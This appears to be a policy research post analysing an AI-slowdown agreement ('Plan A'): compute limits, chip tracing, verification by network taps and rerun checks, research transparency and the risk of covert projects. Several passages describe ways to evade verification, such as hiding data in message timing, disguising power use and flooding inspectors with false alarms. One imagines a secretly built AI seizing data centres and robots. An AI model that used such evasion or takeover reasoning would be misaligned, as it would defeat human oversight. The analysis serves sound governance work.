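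Kokotajlo's side replied that this is one of about five plans competitive with the one in the scenario. The storyteller wanted to go further and dismantle the chip industry, which belongs with proposals for a full halt. Kokotajlo's side called that plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but raised a difficulty that also applies to Plan A*. A secret project with 100,000 chips gives a country little advantage when legal data centres hold billions, but much more when legal compute is scarce. The project can also keep improving its algorithms for years.

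This problem gets worse over time as algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous AI needs a million chips to train and algorithms double in efficiency every year. After 15 years, about 30 chips would be enough. Even if the shortage of compute halved the pace of progress, about 5,500 would be enough. Alexander's worry about small laboratories would then come true, and governments that distrust each other could no longer make a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few machines. Plan A* could last for decades only if a shortage of chips greatly slowed algorithmic progress. The claim that 90% of algorithmic progress depends on compute would support that if true, but it is as rough an estimate as the storyteller's factor of two.

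The authors also find a long slowdown with weak AI systems less appealing because they count on strong systems to do much of the alignment research. Someone who expects human researchers to do most of the useful work would find Plan A* more attractive.

The two designs overlap, because a government can let total compute grow while limiting how much of it goes to AI research. This would slow algorithmic progress, and officials would enforce the limit by counting chips, so they would have to judge far fewer individual ideas.

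### Dividing compute between customers and research

The United States could also do this before any agreement with China. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo told the Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that leading companies spend around half their compute on AI research and development, and that cutting this to about 10% would significantly slow the race. Companies could use the freed chips to serve customers, which would lower prices, or to do safety research. IFP would encourage a similar shift, but only after a company had crossed one of IFP's thresholds.

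A simple rule of this kind would reserve about 80% of compute for customers and leave 20% for research. The AI Futures Project worked out a more detailed version in August, with at least 70% for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave a company at most 5% for making its models more capable. A government that wanted a complete pause could raise the customers' share to 100%.

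Safety research is hard to define, since much of it also makes models more useful. The group would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of anything they count towards the 25%, with a few approved exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's design. A company that counted capability research as safety research would pay for the compute and share the benefit with all its competitors. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and would rise only if the published work was mainly about safety.

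A company could also get around the rule through serving customers. It could have an outside firm use its models to generate training data and then buy that data, or it could train on records of its customers' conversations. The proposal would forbid both. Auditors with about as much access as a trusted employee would check how the compute was used, and governments would test unreleased models to see whether the shares needed changing.

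Such a rule would slow research only briefly if research starts with half of all compute and the total keeps doubling every seven months, because the amount left for research would soon return to its old level.

| Rule | Share left for improving capabilities | Time until research has as much compute as before |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for customers, 20% for research | Up to 20% | About 9 months |
| Kokotajlo's proposal to the Senate | About 10% | About 16 months |
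| 70% for customers, 25% for safety, 5% for the rest | 5% | About 23 months |

The last row is probably too optimistic. In its own model, the AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which brings the delay back to about 16 months. These figures also leave out AI's effect on the speed of research. As AI systems improve, each chip supports more research, so a cap set at a fixed share of compute gains most of its time early on, when systems are weak. The group would rather gain that time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can contribute more to alignment.

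A fixed share would be a useful first step, and officials could start it with little preparation. To hold back an intelligence explosion for ten years, governments would have to keep lowering the share or limit the total as well.

The group's preferred rule would limit the risk of catastrophe directly. Several independent assessors would estimate how likely each company's work was to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and the government would require the company to keep that estimate below a maximum. As an illustration, the group supposes that racing from automated coding to top-expert level would take a year and a half and carry a 75% risk of an AI takeover, which regulation could reduce to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Divided among three companies, the 40% risk comes to roughly 1% a month for each. The group calls this enormously high and compares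 it with aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Unlike a limit on compute, such a limit would reward a company for choosing safer methods. But nobody has a tested way to measure this risk, companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. A limit on compute is the better rule to begin with, even though it doesn't limit risk directly, because auditors can check a share of compute against a data centre's records.

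## How would each country check the other's chips and data centres?

A limit on compute is useful between rivals only if each government can check that the other is keeping to it. A country could cheat by using chips that inspectors don't know about, or by misusing chips it has declared, for example by training a new model while claiming to serve customers. To guard against both, the parties to Plan A would account for nearly every AI chip in the world and then monitor the data centres that hold them.

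Existing rules offer little to build on. The EU, the United States and China all have laws or initiatives under which developers report on their own systems, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that such reports do not replace outside checks.

### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to control, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that the two governments would tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers. Auditors at the factories would make sure every new chip went to a declared data centre. He regards this as a tighter version of existing controls.

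Controlling the factories matters a great deal because most chips were made recently. If the world's AI capacity keeps doubling every seven months, a register of new chips started in early 2027 would cover about 90% of the capacity in use at the start of 2029. Governments could start the register long before they agreed on anything else.

Older chips are harder to trace, but most are at sites that would be difficult to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the leading AI site of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. If power demand keeps growing at its recent rate, the leading site of 2030 will need about 9,000 megawatts.

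Governments trace many of the remaining chips through sales records. In Hamamoto's account of the scenario, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, governments have accounted for the chips of every company that holds more than about 2,800, which is 0.001% of the world's total. About 1% of sales can't be traced to chips, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because the owners had scrapped the chips. Analysts later use satellite pictures to find data centres that hold half of this missing compute. To find the rest, the governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

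Recent experience with export controls suggests that tracing would be harder than this. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of all the compute in China. Epoch relied on indictments and press investigations, whereas inspectors under an agreement could examine the sellers' records, although these would be least reliable for the chips that inspectors most wanted to find.

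Chips already smuggled matter less than those that disappear between now and the start of 2029, because the total number of chips is growing. Even 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents would be only 0.8% of the 200 million that the AI Futures Project expects by then.

Accounts of Plan A give several figures for how much compute governments could locate, but the figures measure different things. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarized Kokotajlo's interview, report that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare, though some owners might try to conceal their chips. Alexander's figure of 98.5% is the share of existing chips that he says the project expects governments to track down.

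In the scenario's estimate, China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and did so competently. This range, which a reader quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, is an 80% interval, so the project allows a one-in-five chance that the true share lies outside it. Members of the team disagreed about hidden projects while writing and remain very uncertain.

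In the scenario, China has 20% of the world's compute in 2032, so hiding 1.4% of the world's compute would mean hiding 7% of its own. The United States would then have only 93% of China's chips under inspection. Alexander writes that it could be confident of having at least 98.5%, but that figure seems to count hidden chips as a share of the world's chips rather than China's. Whether 93% is acceptable depends on what a secret project could do with the few chips left uninspected.

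### Telling training from inference

Once governments have found the chips, they would move scattered ones into declared data centres and fit the large sites with monitoring equipment. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the physical security this needs. Guards or cameras would watch everyone who enters and every device they touch. Sensors would detect radio or sound signals that might carry data out of the building. Inspectors would also check the cabling, since electronic monitoring fails if data can leave through an unmonitored cable.

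Finding out what the chips are computing is harder. Training and inference differ in ways that inspectors can measure without reading customers' conversations or the company's model weights.

During inference the weights stay the same, and little more than text goes in and out. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate changes to the weights and send them to one another. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, a full set of changes is a terabyte.

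Equipment that restricts a site to inference would greatly slow the data exchanges between racks (the cabinets that hold the chips) that training requires. Engineers would remove the fast network that connects the racks and limit how fast each rack could send data over the slower network that remains. A rack that serves text probably needs only a few megabytes a second. Ordinary training would require a rack to send one terabyte every ten seconds or so, which would take about 28 hours at a limit of ten megabytes a second.

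How strict the limit should be depends on how much compute is hidden relative to how much is declared. If a country has hidden 0.1% of the world's compute, inspectors would want to slow illicit training on declared chips about a thousandfold. All the declared chips together would then be about as useful for cheating as the hidden ones, so a stricter limit would gain little.

The network limit alone may fall well short of that. Researchers are developing training methods in which machines exchange compressed updates only occasionally. Developers have used this approach to train a 72-billion-weight model on 20 groups of machines, and a rough extrapolation from that run suggests that the limit would slow such training only about tenfold. Nobody has shown that these methods work across the thousands of racks in a frontier data centre. The limit would also have to be looser for some customers,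 because generating video or running an agent that watches a screen takes far more traffic than generating text.

Inspectors could strengthen the limit by wiping each rack's memory at intervals and reloading only an approved model, so that a partly trained model could never carry over from one interval to the next. In an early test, wiping a rack in a way the other side could verify took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, enough to store 100 copies of a trillion-weight model. Keeping storage drives out of the racks would avoid most of this problem and might cut the time to under an hour.

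A site where training is allowed needs a different method, and most designs use network taps, which are devices that copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) describes taps that would pass on no readable content. Each tap would calculate a hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint of the data. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data.

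The inspecting government receives the hashes, with the time and addressing details of each message, while the company keeps the messages themselves. If inspectors later ask to check a message, the company can't swap in a harmless one, because its hash wouldn't match.

In principle, taps on the cables leaving the building would be enough, because a company would gain little from anything it ran inside unless it could get instructions in and results out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, therefore propose tapping every wire between a site's AI machines and the outside world. But people can hide information in the timing or addressing details of messages, so Cankaya recommends further taps inside the site if the outer ones can't eliminate this.

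Inspectors could more easily measure how much electricity a site uses, but power readings are weak evidence because a company could probably make training look like inference. One experimenter had an AI system write training code that controlled power use closely enough to trace the outline of a reclining man when plotted over time.

### Running samples again

A hash shows that the company hasn't altered its records, but not what work they describe. To find that out, inspectors choose some jobs at random and rerun them on separate computers.

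In Cankaya's design, these computers sit in a sealed area and release only an answer in a form both governments have agreed on, such as whether the results matched. The customers' data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. Both governments have to trust this facility, but neither has to trust a chip the other made. Several computers from different suppliers do the same calculation and check one another. The parts that both sides must rely on, such as cables and optical splitters, are simple enough to inspect.

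Inspectors can also tell training from inference by rerunning jobs, without anyone reading the text. Suppose they must be able to reproduce every output from an approved model and a small input. Even for a very long inference job, with a million tokens (words or pieces of words), the input is only about two megabytes. A training step can't meet this rule because it starts from the partly trained model from the previous step. For a large model, that is ten to twenty terabytes, or five to ten million times the size of the long job's input.

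Inspectors would probably catch a big training run by checking only a small share of jobs, because such a run takes many jobs. If a fraction *f* of all jobs break the rules and inspectors check *n* jobs at random, the chance that they miss every violation is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If one job in a thousand breaks the rules, 5,000 checks would miss every violation less than 1% of the time. If only one in a million does, the same number of checks would miss every violation 99.5% of the time, so sampling is a poor way to catch a single forbidden request.

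Cankaya adds that a country hoping to cheat secretly has to avoid detection every time, because being caught once is enough to expose it. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain.

A mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof could eventually replace the sealed facility. It lets a company prove that it ran an approved model without showing anyone the model. In experiments with tiny models, producing the proof took over a million times as long as the original calculation. That would be practical if inspectors asked for proof of only one token in a billion, since the proofs would then use about 0.1% of the company's compute. But each token depends on all the text before it, and if each proof also had to cover 10,000 earlier tokens, the proofs would need about ten times the whole data centre's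 compute.

### One training run, from declaration to check

Suppose a Chinese company wants to train a model in 2031 with a run of 500,000 steps, each of which changes the weights once. Under the design Cankaya describes, with illustrative numbers, the check would go roughly as follows.

1. The company declares which chips it will use and for how long. It supplies hashes of its code, its training data and the starting weights. Under Plan A it would also publish the code and methods.
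2. During the run, American taps record a hash of each message they observe. The company keeps the messages and saves a copy of the partly trained model every 100 steps.
3. American inspectors pick 500 steps at random. The company could not have known in advance which ones they would choose.
4. The company loads the code, the data and the nearest saved model for each of those steps into the sealed facility. The facility confirms that their hashes match the recorded ones, runs the steps again and compares the results.
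5. Inspectors add up how much computing the declared work required and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time. A large gap may mean that the chips were also doing something else.

If the company had secretly altered 1% of the steps, there is about a 0.7% chance that all 500 checks would miss it. Each check starts from the nearest earlier saved copy of the model, on average about 50 steps back, so the checks would use only about 5% as much compute as the original run. Saving the model more often would reduce this but take more storage.

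For the results to match, both calculations must follow exactly the same order of arithmetic, because computers round numbers and the small differences add up. Some companies already use software that guarantees this, and one company estimates that it slows the computation by about 5%.

This check would show that the company trained the model it declared, but testers would have to judge separately whether the model is below the capability ceiling. Inspectors could then use the hashes to confirm that a data centre is running the same model that passed the tests.

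### Cost

Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that monitoring would then add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. For a site like Colossus, whose hardware cost about $7 billion, that would be $7–70 million.

Cankaya's more detailed estimates are similar. Taps on the cables leaving a site would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price, because relatively little data passes through them. Optical taps inside the site would cost about 0.2–1.5%, even though they would capture only samples of the traffic. For Colossus, that comes to $14–105 million, so extensive internal taps could push the cost above Kokotajlo's range. These figures exclude guards, inspectors and the computers that rerun samples. Even if the full cost were several times higher, it would still be small compared with the cost of the chips.

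### Could the equipment be ready in one or two years?

The main 2025 studies give some support to the idea that verification is possible, but less to Alexander's estimate of one or two years. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, examined several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. They argue that governments' ability to reach an agreement may depend on whether they can verify it.

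Other researchers that year identified six largely independent approaches to checking AI development, including devices attached to chips and programmes for whistleblowers. If each approach caught only half of all violations and their failures were unrelated, the six together would miss one in 64. But the researchers concluded only that states could "eventually" rely on them, and many engineering problems remained unsolved. Another 2025 review, which included limits on the connections between chips, gave only rough estimates of how long each mechanism would take to develop and described research in the field as nascent.

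Researchers have made a little progress since then. According to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, they have mostly agreed on a minimum design, in which the operator declares its work and the other side checks it with added devices and a sealed group of computers. This design doesn't need new chips with built-in monitors, which could take six to ten years to design, manufacture and certify.

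*AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot that combines taps with repeated calculations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing verification equipment on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team attacks Lucid's equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This will provide better evidence than a demonstration by the builder, because the equipment is meant to withstand an opponent.

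One rack is a long way from a site with hundreds of thousands of chips. *Fides*, an open-source software version of a tap, reports how Amodo graded the 17 pieces of engineering work that its approach needs. Only four were active, while six had not started and seven were not on track. Amodo graded memory wiping as uncertain. (These numbers add up to 18, so one item may appear twice.)

An estimate of one to two years seems plausible for equipment that restricts a site to inference and for taps on its outer cables, because commercial parts exist for both. Stock exchanges, for example, already use devices that can read traffic at very high speeds. The estimate seems optimistic for equipment that checks large training runs. Cankaya expects equipment for tapping the copper cables inside racks to need at least a year before manufacturing could begin, and the manufacturers of the surrounding parts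 would have to cooperate. The estimate also assumes a serious effort, and judging by the list of inactive projects, nobody seems to be making one yet.

A delay would make the initial training halt longer but would not necessarily prevent it, because the equipment for checking a halt is the closest to being ready.

### Small sites, linked sites and tampering

Inspectors can't monitor every small computer room, so the agreement needs a minimum size for inspection. In the scenario, a company could hold about 2,800 H100s without having to account for them. If it ran them at half their top speed to repeat a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the size of the largest in 2025, the run would take about 11 years. But if algorithms doubled in efficiency every year, after five years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about four months. Governments would have to keep lowering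 the minimum, which would add many more sites to inspect each time.

Companies could also spread one training run over several sites. If all the sites are declared, inspectors can use the taps to check this, because the hash of what leaves one building should match the hash of what arrives at another. Banning such transfers would also stop a company from moving a finished model to a site better suited to serving customers, as a commenter on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* pointed out. Undeclared sites are harder to check, since no tap records what reaches them. Inspectors would have to notice unexplained traffic leaving a declared site, or find the undeclared ones in other ways.

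Either side might tamper with the monitoring equipment. The country under inspection could practise in secret on copies, but it would have to defeat every layer at once. Turning a device off would not work, because inspectors would notice the missing hashes. Cankaya expects attackers to focus instead on the supply chain and on swapping devices during construction, so both governments would need to protect the equipment from the factory onwards.

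The inspecting country might use its access to steal the model, training secrets or customers' messages. Limiting how much information can leave the sealed facility protects the model well. At a thousand bits per second, copying a trillion-weight model would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry about 11 megabytes a day, which is enough for a training secret or many customers' messages. Plan A makes the theft of training secrets less of a concern by publishing them, but customers' privacy would depend on restricting the facility to answers so short and standardized that they could carry almost nothing else.

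### Deciding what an alarm means

A failed match could mean cheating, but it could also come from a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of jobs a day. If one honest job in 100,000 failed by accident, a million checks a day would produce ten false alarms, or about 3,650 a year. Treating each one as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but a government that got used to dismissing them would be easy to fool.

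Some rules are much easier to check than others. Checking whether a data centre is running an approved model gives a fairly clear yes or no. Cankaya also wants to detect forbidden uses of approved models, partly by having AI inspectors read samples inside the sealed facility. A commenter on the working paper doubted this would deter anyone, because the inspectors would raise so many false alarms that a cheat could persuade the other side to ignore them. That objection seems right for any rule that depends on judging what a user intended, so the early agreement would be safer if it relied on lists of approved models and limits on computing.

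Even clear evidence is useful only if someone acts on it. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay that otherwise praises the plan, argues that every instrument in it ultimately depends on human judgement under extreme pressure. It cites the scenario's own list of ways the plan could fail, in which the monitoring mostly works but regulators defer to the companies they oversee, or leaders explain the evidence away because they want to go ahead.

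The essay proposes a code of conduct for the people in charge, including a commitment to tell the truth even when it is against their interests. It identifies the problem better than it solves it, since a leader willing to ignore evidence of a violation would probably ignore a promise too. Cankaya's proposal is more practical. The two governments would study common false alarms before relying on the system, and would agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end by deciding whether each mismatch was an error or cheating. For example, after a single mismatch, inspectors might run the same job again on different machines. After a second at the same site within a month, they might be entitled to check everything the site had done that week.

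## If research is published, could a secret project overtake the agreement?

Besides letting inspectors check training runs, Plan A would require total research transparency, under which developers publish their training code, algorithms and experimental results as they go. Rivals, academics and foreign governments could all read them. The rule's main drawback is that anyone running a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the inspectors, could read them too.

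### What developers would publish

In the scenario's preferred design, companies train models and run experiments only in research data centres, while separate inference data centres run the finished models for customers. Each research data centre keeps two stores of information. One holds what must stay secret: the model weights, the calculations inside the models, part of the training data and some of the training settings. No human, including the company's own researchers, can look at this store directly. The other holds everything else, including code and the reasoning that AI systems write out as they work.

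Anyone may ask for material from the second store, and whatever leaves the site also goes into a free public database. Outsiders can rent chips at the site and use them much as the company's staff do. For example, they could test a half-trained model or have an AI system read the internal records and report on one line of research.

To protect the weights, each site may send out only about one megabyte of data a second, and people who want information bid for a share of that. A thief who controlled the whole channel could still get a trillion-weight model out in under 12 days. But everything that leaves is public, so the thief would have to hide the weights inside ordinary-looking reports. If the hidden data made up 1% of the traffic, the theft would take about three years. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted the project to work out how much hidden data these channels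 could carry, and believed that nobody was doing so.

### What publication is for

In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarized, Kokotajlo said he wants the rule because AI companies otherwise keep their research secret for competitive reasons. The proposal's main argument for the rule is that it would improve regulation. Governments would have to decide which algorithms to allow and when to raise the capability ceiling, but at present the only experts with up-to-date information work for the companies being regulated. Publication would also inform academics and competitors, and competitors have an incentive to expose a reckless rival. It would also help judges see whether a regulator had good reason to punish a company.

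Publication would also let many more people do useful safety research, because most people with the right skills now work outside the leading companies and can't study the newest models closely. It would be hard to build a model with a hidden loyalty to its maker or to a government, because the training would leave a public record. Publication would also spread power by helping other countries catch up, and would give companies less reason to race for better algorithms.

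Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, makes the case on Planned Obsolescence from her own experience. She had just run a months-long study of the risk that AI companies lose control of their systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. METR had to explain in advance how each piece of information it hoped to publish bore on that risk. It could ask about dangers it already had in mind, but it could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

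Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss the material. During one test, an employee worked alone for three weeks and had to hide his progress from his manager. When METR could discuss the material more widely, the additional people raised a range of points that the small group had missed.

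Cotra thinks publication would also make rules easier to enforce. Many companies say they intend not to put "too much training pressure" on their models' written reasoning. An inspector would struggle to apply a rule that vague, but outside experts who could see the training would notice when a company violated the rule's intent.

Cotra's account is good evidence that audits work badly when companies control the questions and the answers. It is weaker evidence for publishing everything, because auditors with a legal right to full access could ask open questions too. She expects governments to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop. Total transparency would wipe out some of the world's most valuable intellectual property, and the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China.

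### Lost secrets and free-riding

The scenario acknowledges that the leading companies and much of the American government would probably oppose the rule. Companies might also have a legal claim to compensation. A softer version would require them to describe their methods in public patents, so competitors could read about the methods but not use them for some years. Regulators would still get most of what they need, but AI would spread more slowly, and a covert project would ignore the patents.

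A commenter on the announcement pointed out that published research becomes a public good that everyone can use, and that companies tend to spend too little on public goods. They might also switch to work that pays off only with their own private data or hardware. The AI Futures Project replied that less spending on new algorithms is an advantage, because it wants most progress to come from compute.

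The same effect is a problem for safety research. The group would offer large subsidies for alignment work. It also suggests a temporary patent on a safety technique, which would let its developer deploy more capable models for a while. The subsidy looks better, because a safety technique does the most good when every company adopts it immediately. Requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety, as the group has proposed for the United States, would also avoid the problem, since it doesn't depend on profit.

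Publication could also discourage some kinds of safety research, because a company that couldn't keep the results quiet might avoid tests that could show its model behaving badly. Outsiders could run many of those tests themselves, though, if they could afford the chips.

Another commenter noted that people make good arguments both for publishing AI research and for guarding it against hackers, which suggested to them that nobody knows enough to choose a policy that can't be undone. Governments that changed their minds about publishing could stop releasing new work, but they couldn't take back what people had already read.

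### How much would leak?

The paper compares total research transparency with two more secretive arrangements. One is filtered transparency, in which research takes place inside a secure site. American and Chinese auditors have enough access to check what happens there, and they remove sensitive details from their reports before sending them out. Researchers can still go home, and according to the paper, most leaks would probably come from what they remember.

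Algorithmic security would stop this by isolating the researchers and auditors for long periods, with almost no outside contact. In the strictest version, the public would receive only an occasional yes or no, so everyone outside would have to trust the auditors completely.

One of the scenario's authors estimated how much each arrangement would give away and how much safety information it would make public.

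| Arrangement | Algorithmic and data progress leaked | Model weights leaked | Total progress a covert project could use | Safety-relevant information made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The totals assume that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. A covert project gets the first half by learning the methods. It can get the second half only by stealing weights, since it lacks the chips to repeat the training. For total research transparency, the sum is

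0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10% = 38.5%,

which the author gives as 38%. The same method gives 24% for filtered transparency and about 7% for algorithmic security.

The author's table labels the column with 67%, 47% and 14% as the fraction "defended". This must be a slip, because the totals are correct only if those numbers are the fraction leaked, which is how the group's separate estimates list them. If the heading were right, total research transparency would leak about 22% of progress and algorithmic security 43%, so the most secretive arrangement would leak the most.

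Although developers publish nearly all their code, only 67% of progress would leak. The rest comes mostly from large sets of training data, which stay secret.

These are very rough guesses from people who say they aren't security experts and would like forecasts from those who are, including how long each leak would take. Timing matters a lot, since a method that reaches a covert project three years late helps it much less than one it can read the same day. The estimates also depend on the even split of progress between algorithms and compute. If regulators managed to get 80% of progress from compute, total research transparency would leak only about 21%.

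On these numbers, filtered transparency looks like a poor trade-off. It reduces the leak by a little over a third, but the public loses more than half of the safety information. It would also revive companies' interest in dangerous methods, such as reasoning that people can't read. A company that could keep such a method from its competitors would have a reason to persuade the auditors that the method was safe. Algorithmic security protects secrets much better, but almost nobody outside could tell whether the regulators were doing their job.

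The proposal calls for total research transparency, based on the judgment that bad regulation is a greater worry than covert projects. Whether that judgment is right depends on how far a covert project could get.

### How large could a covert project be?

Accounts of hidden chips use three percentages that are easy to confuse. The last column applies each to the 2029 total of 200 million H100-equivalents.

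| Share of the world's total | What it measures | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | All the chips that governments fail to trace, whoever owns them | About 3 million |
| 0.5% | The median estimate of what China could divert with a competent effort | About 1 million |
| 0.25% | The covert project in the scenario's example | 500,000 |

The first figure is the remainder from the 98.5% estimate in Astral Codex Ten. Many of these chips would belong to smugglers' customers or other scattered owners, so no single project would have them all. The author who gives the 0.5% estimate thinks an American covert project could be about as large, but the group has studied that case less closely. The group has also published a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which doesn't account for the chance that inspectors find the project.

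In the scenario's example, the covert project builds top-expert-dominating AI in about 2043 and superintelligence about a year later. If the companies had kept racing, they would have reached superintelligence in 2031, about a year after the agreement takes full effect. One reader could not see why the covert project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, especially when it can read everyone else's research.

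The AI Futures Project replied that a secret project would have far fewer chips than the companies would have used in a race. In a race, about half of the world's 200 million chips would be doing AI research, so a secret project with 500,000 chips would have one two-hundredth as many. If research speed depended on chips alone, the project would take 200 years to do what the companies would have done in one.

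Published research would shorten this a lot. To do the work of 100 million chips, the covert project needs methods about 200 times as efficient, which takes nearly eight doublings. If algorithms double in efficiency every year and two-thirds of each year's improvement reaches the project, as in the leakage table, the project would catch up in about 11 years. If regulators halved the pace, it would need about 23. The scenario's estimate is roughly 14 years. The project's own discoveries would shorten both the 11-year and 23-year estimates, so the agreement's safety depends heavily on whether regulators can slow algorithmic progress.

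Hardware failure might help the inspectors. One commenter thought most AI chips break after about five years of use, and couldn't recall the paper addressing this. If chips do fail that quickly, a project that hid its chips in 2028 would lose most of them by the mid-2030s and have to replace them while governments were tracking every new chip. The project could keep spares in storage, but it would then have fewer chips to run.

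Meanwhile, the legal data centres would keep growing. If the world's compute quadruples every year, 500,000 H100-equivalents would be about 0.004% of the total by the start of 2032. A covert project of that size would be weaker compared with everyone else, but new ones would be harder to rule out. To be sure that nobody is hiding 500,000, inspectors would need to account for 99.75% of the world's compute in 2029 and 99.996% in 2032.

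The group expects that by 2040 it will be very confident there is no covert project, thanks to better monitoring and reliable lie detectors. Someone on the group's side put the chance of such lie detectors at about two in three if AI stops at top-expert level, and said they weren't essential to the plan. The group thinks inspectors would very likely find a project of this size even without lie detectors, but it is less sure of that.

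### The chance that one succeeds

One of the scenario's authors estimates a roughly 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the agreement in the first ten years, or comes close enough to force the other parties to act. The author considers the collapse of the deal a greater danger, and a colleague puts the chance of that at about 50%.

The 20% seems high given the same author's view that perhaps neither country is likely to attempt a large covert project. If the chance of an attempt were 40%, half of attempts would have to succeed or come close within ten years, which is faster than in the scenario's example. The author may be allowing for larger diversions, since the group can't rule out that China would hide three times the median amount.

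Opinions also differ on whether a government would attempt a secret project. One participant in the discussion argued that leaders frightened enough to sign such an agreement would be too frightened to break it secretly. Another replied that each country could still gain power from an AI slightly stronger than the agreed limit. Fear of AI would make both sides choose a lower limit, but it wouldn't remove the temptation to go slightly above it.

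The first participant also thought that a covert project would be more dangerous under Plan A than in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. Under Plan A, a secretly built AI could help its owners seize some of the huge legal data centres, then connect itself to an economy full of robots and drones. In a world without these, the AI would have to build its own factories, and other countries would probably notice. A few hidden chips are therefore a minor threat compared with billions of legal ones only if the legal ones are not seized.

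As a rough estimate, if the 20% risk fell in proportion to the leak, filtered transparency would reduce it to about 12% and algorithmic security to about 4%. This probably overstates the benefit of secrecy, because the risk also depends on hidden chips. On these figures, filtered transparency would be the better choice if the poorer public oversight under algorithmic security raised the risk of disaster by more than about eight percentage points. Nobody has measured that effect, but one of the authors' guesses suggests that the quality of regulation matters much more. It puts the chance of a great future at 95% if Plan A runs as described, and at 50% for a slowdown of the same length that relies only on crude limits on compute.

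### A much more efficient algorithm

All these estimates assume that algorithms improve fairly steadily. If somebody discovered a method 200 times as efficient, the covert project could use 500,000 chips to do what once took 100 million. Under total research transparency, the project might read about the discovery. The commenter who expects superhuman AI to run on modest hardware quoted Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, who thinks that tens of thousands of groups could train superintelligence once the right approach is known.

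Legal developers would also have the new method, and far more chips to run it on. But they would have agreed not to build AI beyond top-expert level during the pause. Their advantage in chips would keep a covert project from overtaking them only if governments found the project in time or ended the slowdown by letting legal developers move ahead.

The commenter would therefore restrict the spread of AI research by law, as the United States did with military radar. Only researchers with security clearance would see advanced work. Chinese officials and scientists would be present in American laboratories, and American ones in Chinese laboratories. The commenter thinks publication has often sped up the field. For example, Google published the 2017 paper on the transformer, the model design on which OpenAI and Anthropic later built their businesses.

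Kokotajlo's side answered that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe, and that limits on speech are generally harmful. They were open to the restrictions if governments had the will and could reduce the harm. A third participant argued that, with Chinese scientists in American laboratories, both governments would learn of the discovery, and each could run it secretly on a modest number of chips. Secrecy would then keep the method from small groups but not from the two countries best able to run a covert project. The commenter accepted that this would still be very bad news, and valued secrecy mainly because it would delay the discovery.

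The main reply to the objection is still that most algorithmic progress seems to depend on large amounts of compute. If that is wrong, published research could also make existing models dangerous. Companies have already publicly released the weights of many models, and a new technique might make those models far more capable. A commenter raised this risk in the same discussion, and the authors did not answer it there.

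Another commenter proposed that the agreement's main tripwire should be whether frontier AI still needs enormous compute. Each year, governments could measure how many chips it takes to match the previous year's best model. If the number fell faster than planned, they could switch to filtered transparency while a covert project was still several doublings short. This measurement would give useful warning of steady progress, but the warning would come too late if a single published paper contained the whole improvement.

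## What AI could people and companies use during the slowdown?

Most people would experience the slowdown through the AI products they could buy. Plan A limits which models companies may sell and where those models run. It also promises to keep customers' conversations private, but the reported details of that promise are weak.

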